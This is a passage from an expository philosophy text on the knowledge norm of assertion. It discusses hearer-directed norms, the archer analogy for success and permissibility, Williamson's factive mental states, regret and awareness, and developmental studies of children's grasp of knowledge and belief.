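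The doctor has done something wrong, and the reason has to do with knowledge. But leaving the patient's file open on the desk would have been wrong for the same reason, and that isn't an assertion, so the rule the doctor broke seems to be a rule of drug trials. Seal's case shows that spreading knowledge isn't always good for enquiry, but this is less of a problem for Kelp and Simion if their norm evaluates assertions only *as* assertions.

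Some ordinary assertions also don't serve this function. A pupil who answers a teacher's question isn't usually telling the teacher anything new. *Assertion and Its Many Norms* concludes that different types of assertion have different points, and that each type's point determines its norm. Kelp and Simion need not accept this, since a practice can have a function that some instances of it don't serve. But if the pupil must still know the answer, that can't be because this particular assertion would otherwise fail to inform anybody.

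### Norms that look to the hearer

If assertion is for the hearer's benefit, perhaps the norm should mention the hearer. In 2004, Manuel García-Carpintero proposed that one must assert p only if doing so puts one's audience in a position to know p. Charlie Pelling's 2013 version requires an assertion to be fit to give a hearer knowledge, whether or not it does.

Being in a position to know something is roughly having everything knowledge requires except the belief. Willard-Kyle, in *Being in a Position to Know is the Norm of Assertion*, gives the example of a hypochondriac whose tests are all clear and whose doctor says he doesn't have the flu. He can't bring himself to believe that he doesn't have it, so he doesn't know it, but he is in a position to. Someone who would have to look up the capital of Estonia is not yet in a position to know it, because they still need more evidence.

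These norms handle Stella's case easily, since her lesson puts her pupils in a position to know about human evolution whatever she believes. Ferreira Filho (2025), in *From objections to KNA to a case for a hearer-centered norm*, uses her example to argue that speakers often give hearers something epistemically valuable without meeting the knowledge norm. On this view, people naturally expect speakers to know what they say, but a successful practice of assertion doesn't require them to.

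Stella's example shows that hearers can gain knowledge that the speaker lacks, but not that the norm has to mention hearers. Willard-Kyle permits her assertion with a rule about the speaker: people should assert p only if *they* are in a position to know p. Stella has the evidence and is in a position to know, even though her faith keeps her from believing. The rule also forbids "Your ticket lost", since nobody is in a position to know that from the odds alone.

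Willard-Kyle's main objection to the hearer-directed norms uses two characters from *Les Misérables*. The former convict Jean Valjean could properly say to Inspector Javert, "You'll never believe that I've changed even though I have!" Javert would have to put the same claim as "Valjean has changed but I'll never believe it". This is a Moorean sentence, and nobody can know their own Moorean sentence, so Javert can't be in a position to know what Valjean tells him. Valjean therefore breaks both hearer-directed norms, even though his remark sounds fine and he can know that it is true.

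The word "never" matters because it leaves Javert no way to accept all of Valjean's remark. If a speaker instead says "You don't know this yet, but you've won", the winner can accept all of it, coming to know that they have won and that they didn't know it a moment ago. Valjean's remark would be just as acceptable if he meant it literally, so it doesn't help a defender of the hearer-directed norms to say that he is exaggerating.

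Pelling later changed his mind and applied his norm to telling instead of asserting. This change may not avoid the problem, because Valjean seems to be *telling* Javert that he will never believe it. The example is less of a problem for Kelp and Simion's claim that assertion in general exists to give hearers knowledge, because that claim allows for exceptions. But it counts against their line 4, since Valjean's remark isn't disposed to give Javert knowledge, and there seems to be nothing bad about it.

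Hearer-directed norms can also make speakers answerable for things that have nothing to do with them. Suppose a woman gives a stranger correct directions to the station, but someone has convinced the stranger that she is a habitual liar. The stranger has strong evidence against whatever she says, and so isn't in a position to know the way. García-Carpintero's norm implies that she shouldn't have given the directions. Pelling's norm avoids this result, because directions can be fit to give hearers knowledge even if this hearer doesn't gain any.

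### Shooting well and missing

An archer who allows for the wind, aims carefully and releases cleanly has shot well, even if a sudden gust carries the arrow wide. A beginner who shuts his eyes and hits the bullseye has succeeded despite shooting badly. Whether a shot succeeds is therefore a separate question from whether anyone can fault the archer.

Several philosophers make a similar distinction for assertion. Marsili suggests one version, that assertions aim at truth, and Kneer and Marsili use the surveys to support it. In a 2014 paper, Turri held that knowledge is the standard for *good* assertions and justification the standard for *permissible* ones. Graham reaches nearly the same view, that the best assertions express knowledge but an assertion can be permissible with less.

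The cat owner's honest answer is then like the archer's shot. It failed, which explains why something seems wrong with it, but she did nothing that needs an excuse. Withdrawing the claim about the red couch is like admitting a miss, and doesn't imply that the shopper should have kept quiet. The people who said that Maria "should not" claim to have the missing watch could have meant that her answer would miss its target.

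The answer from the stopped clock succeeds if the aim of assertion is truth, but if the aim is knowledge, it resembles the arrow in a well-known example from Ernest Sosa. One gust blows the arrow off course and another blows it back, so it hits the target, but not because of the archer's skill.

Moorean sentences and lotteries suggest that the aim of assertion is knowledge. "It is raining but I don't know that it is" may well be true, so a speaker who aimed only at truth could succeed by asserting it. If the aim is knowledge, the speaker admits to failing while making the assertion, which would explain why the sentence sounds so strange. Similarly, someone who says "Your ticket lost" before learning the result will almost certainly succeed if the aim is only truth, but can see in advance that they will fail if the aim is knowledge, however good the odds.

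This also suggests a possible standard for permission. If it makes sense to shoot only with good reason to expect a hit, then it makes sense to assert p only with good reason to think that one knows p. This standard is close to Smithies's norm and gives similar verdicts about the cat, the clock and the lottery. It can also explain the force of "You don't know that!", because a speaker who accepts the objection no longer has good reason to expect the assertion to succeed.

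Stella's case fits best if the aim of assertion is to give *hearers* knowledge, since she has every reason to expect her pupils to learn from her. This version may even explain why she shouldn't add "but I don't believe it", which Lackey found hard to explain. Pupils who heard that might stop trusting the lesson.

However, an aim doesn't create a duty by itself. An archer alone in a field is free to shoot with her eyes shut. Graham compares this to exercise, which may be good for people even if no social norm requires them to go to the gym. Something else has to explain why people must not make careless assertions.

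Graham's answer is that communities enforce social norms, which are shared expectations that people back up with praise and blame. A norm for assertion helps to keep speakers reliable. Someone selling a used car would often do better by saying that the brakes are fine without checking them. If doing this damages sellers' reputations, they have a reason to check. Willard-Kyle adds that hearers need a *common* standard. If some speakers said whatever was probable and others only what was certain, it would be hard to know how far to believe anyone. This is a reason to have some shared standard, much as drivers need to agree on a side of the road, but it doesn't settle which standard to have.

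Blame is most useful when it makes people more careful, and people can't avoid bad luck by being more careful. Communities therefore have a reason to enforce a norm of justification even if they value knowledge more. Marsili and Wiegmann's participants seem to have thought this way. Of those who called Maria's false answer permissible, 74% said that her responsibility was to answer on the evidence available to her, and 26% said that she had a responsibility to tell the truth but was excusable.

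Turri gave up the 2014 view because the experiments on excuse validation convinced him that people who approve of reasonable false assertions are merely excusing them. Graham argues that the later experiments remove this reason and that the 2014 view now looks well supported.

A defender of the knowledge norm could answer that communities don't enforce every rule they have. Graham himself mentions the rules against contact in professional basketball, which referees seldom apply strictly. Assertion might likewise have a strict rule requiring knowledge, while people enforce only a weaker one. But a rule that nobody enforced would do little to keep speakers reliable, so the purpose of assertion would give us no reason to think the strict rule exists.

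## Seeing, remembering, regretting: other factive mental states

If someone asks "How do you know it's raining?", it is usually enough to reply "I can see that it is", because seeing that it's raining is a way of knowing it. Williamson (2000), in *A State of Mind*, proposes that knowing is the most general factive mental state. On this view, anyone who sees or remembers that p thereby knows that p, just as anything red or green is thereby coloured. Anyone who knows something also knows it in some particular way, though not every way has a name.

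Williamson doesn't offer this as a definition, since people can understand "know" without having the idea of seeing, just as they can understand "coloured" without having the idea of green. But the proposal suggests that knowledge matters to people because they care about states of mind that have to match the world, and "know" covers all of them. The knowledge norm then requires speakers to be in *some* such state, without specifying which.

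### Which states count

Williamson picks out the relevant states by looking at verbs that take a "that" clause. He uses four tests:

- The verb applies only to truths. "She knew that he was guilty" implies that he was guilty. "She guessed that he was guilty" may suggest it, but a speaker can add "incorrectly".
- The verb describes a state, not a process. "She is proving that there are infinitely many primes" is good English, but "She is knowing that there are infinitely many primes" is not.
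- The verb attributes an attitude to a proposition, which the person has to grasp. Someone who has never heard of chess can see Olga playing chess, but can't see *that* she is playing chess.
- The verb's meaning doesn't break down into simpler meanings, as the meaning of "believes truly" does.

A phrase of several words can still pass the last test. "She felt that the bone was broken" may report a mistaken hunch, but "She could feel that the bone was broken" means roughly that she knew it by touch. The meaning of "could feel" here isn't simply the meanings of "could" and "feel" combined.

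| Expression | Only truths | State | Attitude to a proposition | No simpler parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| knows, sees, remembers | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| learns, forgets | yes | no | yes | yes |
| believes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| believes truly | yes | yes | yes | no |
| is right | yes | yes | no | perhaps |

The claim would fail without these restrictions. People can forget only truths, but someone who forgets that the shop shuts early stops knowing it. Someone can also be right by pure luck that the shop shuts early, without knowing it. Jennifer Nagel explains in *Factive verbs and factive mental states* that "is right" doesn't describe a mental state, because a report can be right that a governor took bribes but can't know anything.

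"Know" therefore has a unique place among the verbs that pass the tests. Suppose an invented verb, "schnow", also passed and followed from all the others. Whoever schnows p would know p, and whoever knows p would schnow p, so the two verbs would apply in the same cases. But this argument assumes that "know" follows from all the others, and a single exception would refute that assumption.

### Regret

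Williamson also counts regretting as a factive attitude. "I regret that they lost, but I don't know whether they lost" sounds wrong in much the same way as a Moorean sentence. The speaker conveys knowledge of the loss and then denies having it.

Moorean sentences and sentences about regret sound odd for different reasons, however. A Moorean sentence stops sounding odd when it is about somebody else, as in "It's raining but he doesn't know it." "He regrets that they lost, but he doesn't know whether they lost" still sounds odd, as Lee observes about a similar example. The oddity of the regret sentence therefore comes from its content, not from the act of asserting it. This supports the claim that regretting implies knowing, but it isn't further evidence for the knowledge norm.

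Logins reports in *Persistent burglars and knocks on doors* that Robert Gordon took many other emotions to require knowledge, including being glad, angry or surprised that something is so. Other philosophers doubt this, and Gettier cases give them some support. Suppose a fan mistakes last year's match report for today's and concludes that his team lost 2–1 today. They did lose 2–1 today, but he doesn't know that. It still seems natural to say that he is upset that they lost. Gordon's supporters would have to say that he is upset only because he *thinks* they lost.

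John Hyman has a different worry, that emotions aren't states of knowing at all. Nobody can answer "How do you know they lost?" with "I regret it." It helps to distinguish, as Lee does, ways of knowing, such as seeing and remembering, from reactions to something the person already knows, such as regret. Logins similarly suggests that being sad about a fact may include knowing it without being a kind of knowledge. Even so, Williamson's comparison with colours fits perception and memory much better than it fits regret.

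### Lee's derivation of the norm

Lee uses the generality of knowledge to derive the knowledge norm from what assertions do in conversation. The derivation adapts Robert Stalnaker's model, in which people in a conversation take some propositions for granted, rule others out and leave the rest open. Suppose two passengers have left open whether the 8.15 train is late, but take for granted that they will miss their connection if it is. One says it is late, and the other accepts this. Both now take for granted that the train is late and that they will miss their connection, and they rule out its being on time. If the assertion was false, they have made two mistakes instead of one.

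The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. The role of assertion is to improve people's shared picture of the world.
2. An assertion that people accept can do this only if it is true. So one must assert only truths.
3. To keep falsehoods out of the picture, people hold speakers responsible for what they assert. So a speaker must be in a strong epistemic position.
4. A speaker's epistemic position consists in their attitude to p, and by line 2 this attitude must be factive.
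5. Factive attitudes with simpler parts, such as guessing correctly, don't guarantee a strong position. Those without simpler parts, such as seeing and remembering, do.
6. So one must assert p only if one has a factive attitude to p that has no simpler parts.
7. Every such attitude implies knowing p. So one must assert p only if one knows p.

A speaker can be in the strong position in line 3 without being able to defend the claim. Someone who recognises their mother's voice on the radio may speak properly even if their only defence is that it sounded like her. But someone who consults a fortune-telling toy and announces that the president is in Taipei has done something wrong, even if the president is there.

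Line 5 is the weakest step. "Believing truly on excellent evidence" also has simpler parts, but unlike guessing correctly, which is a poor basis for an assertion, it guarantees a fairly strong position. Someone who reads a stopped clock at 4.35, when it happens to be right, and reports the time adds a truth to the shared picture and has good reason for it. Lee thinks such an assertion is still defective because it is true by accident. But that is an intuition about a disputed case, and Lee wanted an argument that didn't depend on such intuitions.

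Matthew McGrath suggested foretelling as a possible exception to line 7, since people can foretell only what does happen, but can do so without knowing that it will. Lee replies that "foretell" just means "predict correctly", so it can be analyzed into simpler parts. As a fallback, Lee argues that even if some ordinary factive attitudes don't imply knowledge, the ones that suit the role of assertion do. But without an independent reason to think so, this assumes what the derivation was supposed to prove.

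### Can people see what they don't know?

The most direct challenge to Williamson's claim involves people with misleading evidence about their own senses or memory. Suppose a woman is looking at the rain through her window when a friend persuades her that a drug in her tea is making her hallucinate. She stops believing that it is raining, so on the usual view she doesn't know that it is. But her eyes are working normally, so some philosophers conclude that she sees that it is raining without knowing it.

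Williamson replies that she sees the rain but doesn't see *that* it is raining, because she doesn't know that what she sees is rain. Similarly, someone who has never heard of chess can watch Olga play without seeing that she is playing chess, in that case because they lack the concept. He treats memory in the same way. Someone who wrongly thinks they imagined a childhood storm may remember the storm without remembering that it happened. Ordinary speech gives this reply some support, since "She can see that it's raining, but she doesn't know that it is" sounds contradictory.

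A well-known example about barns is harder to dismiss. A driver looks at a barn in good light and says, "That's a barn." Unknown to her, it is the only real barn in a district full of painted fronts that would have fooled her. Many philosophers deny that she knows it is a barn, yet she seems to meet every requirement for seeing that it is one. Williamson's supporters have to say either that she knows it is a barn or that she sees a barn without seeing that it is one.

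These examples don't provide an obvious alternative to the knowledge norm. The woman at the window thinks she is hallucinating, so it would be reckless of her to tell someone flatly that it is raining. Even if she does see that it is raining, then, seeing it isn't enough for proper assertion. The driver's remark sounds fine, but so does the answer based on the stopped clock, and defenders of the norm can reply in both cases that the speaker broke the norm but has an excuse.

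### Awareness as a wider state

Paul Silva holds that being aware of a fact is a broader state than knowing it. If he is right, "is aware" is a counterexample to Williamson's claim, since it seems to pass all four tests. His view would also suggest a rival norm, that one must assert p only if one is aware that p. This norm has some appeal because it would forbid false assertions, and because the participants in Turri's survey who found "Just so you know" natural also accepted "Just so you're aware".

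But the rival norm has trouble with Moorean sentences. Let Wp mean "the speaker is aware that p", and suppose that the speaker is aware of the whole of "p, but I don't know that p":

1. W(p ∧ ¬Kp), the supposition.
2. Wp ∧ W¬Kp, splitting the conjunction.
3. Wp ∧ ¬Kp, because people can be aware only of truths.

If awareness is wider than knowledge, line 3 describes something possible. The speaker could then satisfy the awareness norm while asserting a Moorean sentence, so the norm wouldn't explain why the sentence sounds absurd. It would still explain the oddity of "It's raining, but I'm not aware that it is", since the same steps lead to the contradiction Wp ∧ ¬Wp. A factive state wider than knowledge may well exist, but a norm based on it would lose one of the main advantages of the knowledge norm.

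### Losing knowledge at a distance

All this assumes that knowledge is itself a mental state, rather than a belief together with facts outside the mind. Bricker (2023), in *Knowledge as a (Non-factive) Mental State*, describes an unwelcome consequence of this assumption. Abraham Lincoln died at 7.22 a.m. on 15 April 1865. If knowing is a mental state, everyone who had known that he was president changed mental state at that moment, including people far away who had not heard of his death.

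Many philosophers accept externalism about the mind, the view that people's mental states can depend on their surroundings. But Martin Smith, who defends the justification norm, has argued that treating knowledge as a mental state would require a much stronger version. In a famous thought experiment, a traveller unknowingly moves to a planet whose lakes contain a liquid other than water, and comes to have thoughts about that liquid. This change is slow and rare and depends on contact with the liquid, whereas changes in knowledge would be instant and common and could happen without any contact.

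Such changes also seem to make no difference to what people do. Williamson thinks that knowledge can explain actions better than true belief. In his example, a burglar searches a house all night because he *knows* that there is a diamond in it. If he merely had a true belief that it was there, based on a false report that it was under the bed, he would probably give up after looking there. Bricker imagines someone removing the diamond while the burglar is in another room. The burglar no longer knows that it is in the house, but he keeps searching exactly as before. Nagel (2020), in *The distinctive character of knowledge*, notes a related difficulty. Anyone who knows something also believes it truly, so it can be hard to say why one of these states rather than the other explains an action.

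Logins answers that Williamson's explanation is about the burglar's state when he entered. People who know something tend to keep believing it when they meet minor evidence against it, such as an empty safe, and this makes a long search more likely. Logins also points out that regret has the same strange consequence. Suppose a man abroad regrets that his fishmonger's shop is still blue, and the owner paints it red that afternoon. The man no longer regrets that it *is* blue, although nothing has changed in his head. Anyone who denies that knowledge is a mental state because of this consequence may have to say the same about regret.

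It might seem that the problem would disappear if people could know falsehoods. Bricker tests three theories that allow this, without endorsing any of them:

- People can know what is very nearly true. But "Lincoln is president" isn't nearly true once he is dead.
- People can know whatever is accurate enough for their purposes. But an office worker still loses her knowledge of the door code when someone changes it, since the old code won't let her in.
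- People know what their community accepts as knowledge. But a settler who is ill in bed would stop knowing that Lincoln was president as soon as her neighbours heard the news at a town meeting.

Giving up factivity therefore wouldn't remove the cost, and it would undermine the usual explanation of Moorean sentences, which relies on it.

The knowledge norm doesn't depend on the outcome of this dispute. The cat owner stops knowing that she has a cat at home when the thieves take it, whether or not this changes her state of mind. It isn't strange for a rule to depend on distant events. A man who has promised to look after a friend's house breaks his promise if he carelessly leaves a pipe dripping and it floods the house while he is out, even before he hears about it.

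### Telling and showing

Turri argues in *Extensions and Connections* that, just as one should assert only what one knows, one should show someone how to do something only if one knows how to do it. The evidence is much like that for the assertion norm. "Do you know how to make a campfire?" can be a request for a demonstration, and "Sorry, I don't know how" is a good reason to decline. If an eight-year-old holds up a shoe and announces a lesson in tying laces, the other children can ask "Do you know how to tie shoelaces?" or object "But you don't know how!", and the eight-year-old can answer by claiming to know how. Offering a demonstration while admitting that one doesn't know how sounds inconsistent, whereas "I don't know how, but I think it's something like this" sounds fine.

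Turri concludes that knowledge is the norm of instruction in general, and that telling requires knowledge of facts while showing requires knowledge of how to do things. This would make the knowledge norm look less like an isolated rule about one speech act.

But the comparison has a weakness, because people can easily assert things they don't know but probably can't show someone how to tie a shoelace without knowing how. If they can't, the children's objection may be like "You can't reach the salt", which predicts failure without appealing to any rule. Turri's examples show that people want teachers to have the skills they teach, but the examples only modestly support a norm.

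### Do children understand knowledge before belief?

If knowledge is belief with something added, children should presumably grasp belief first. In 2021 Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues, in *Knowledge before Belief*, argued for the opposite order. They hold that non-human primates attribute knowledge but not belief, that children attribute knowledge earlier, and that adults do so faster. They look for four signs that a creature is attributing knowledge and not something simpler or weaker:

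- It attributes only what it takes to be true.
- It distinguishes knowledge from true belief.
- It can treat others as knowing things that it doesn't know itself.
- It doesn't tie the state to one sense, such as sight.

In *Knowledge First*, Antilici sets out the evidence from children. In the best-known test of belief, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Most three-year-olds say Sally will look in the box, as though she knew where the marble was, while most five-year-olds say she will look in the basket. Children do well a few months earlier on a test of knowledge, in which they see a toy dog in a drawer and have to say whether Polly, who has never looked inside, knows what is there. Even six-month-olds seem to notice what others can see. They expect a person who repeatedly reaches for one of two objects to go on preferring it, but only if the person could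 see both.

Antilici replies that young children may understand belief but find the tests confusing. When experimenters asked where Sally would look *first*, most three-year-olds answered correctly, and even two-and-a-half-year-olds passed a simplified version. Antilici concludes that the findings are compatible with children grasping belief first. In *There's more to consider than knowledge and belief*, Sobel (2021) adds that in many cases belief seems to come before knowledge in children's development.

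Another question is whether the early successes involve knowledge at all. Pierre Jacob argues in *How relevant to the psychology of mindreading is knowledge-first epistemology?* that noticing someone's ignorance isn't the same as attributing a factive state to them, because failing to know something may not be a mental state. Kneer and Marsili favour the suggestion, made by Michael Tomasello and others, that children first grasp a simpler factive idea, such as perceptual access. A child can say that Polly doesn't know about the dog just by noticing that she hasn't seen it. Rakoczy and Proft (2022), in *Knowledge before belief ascription?*, hold that the answer depends on which kind of "knowledge" is meant.

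To test whether children understand knowing or only seeing, researchers need cases in which someone finds out without seeing, for example when a friend tells Polly about the dog. A child who understands only perceptual access should still treat Polly as ignorant. Phillips and colleagues think the evidence as a whole shows an ability that isn't tied to one sense, but results like the one about Polly don't show this by themselves.

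### Why people need the general concept

Phillips and colleagues suggest that people attribute knowledge mainly in order to learn from others, which fits Craig's idea of the good informant. Nagel points out in a post that people can say "He knows what is behind the wall", but not "He believes what is behind the wall." Someone who needs an informant doesn't yet have the answer, so it is useful to be able to say that another person has it without saying what it is.

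The enquirer also benefits from a concept that covers more than one source. Fred may have seen the tiger, heard it or remembered where it sleeps, and for most purposes Mabel doesn't care which, so a concept of seeing would be too narrow for her. A rule that speakers should assert only what they have seen would also be too narrow, because it would stop people passing on almost everything they had learned from others.

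This may help with a problem Craig's account left unsolved, which is why people refuse to say "know" in rare cases of luck when they gain so little by refusing. If "know" covers states such as seeing and remembering, people don't need a separate reason to exclude the person with the stopped clock, because that person hasn't seen what time it is, doesn't remember it, and hasn't learned it from anyone who knows.

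But Williamson can't fully explain the refusal this way. He says that the woman at the window doesn't see that it is raining *because* she doesn't know that what she sees is rain. If people have to understand knowing to understand seeing that something is so, they can't have built the idea of knowing from the idea of seeing. The suggestion that children start with perceptual access would avoid this circle. A child could first notice who has been in contact with a fact, then extend the idea to people who remember it or have heard about it from someone else. The child wouldn't need the idea of belief until they met people who are wrong. The person who reads a stopped clock wouldn't count as knowing because the clock has put them in contact only with the time at which it stopped.
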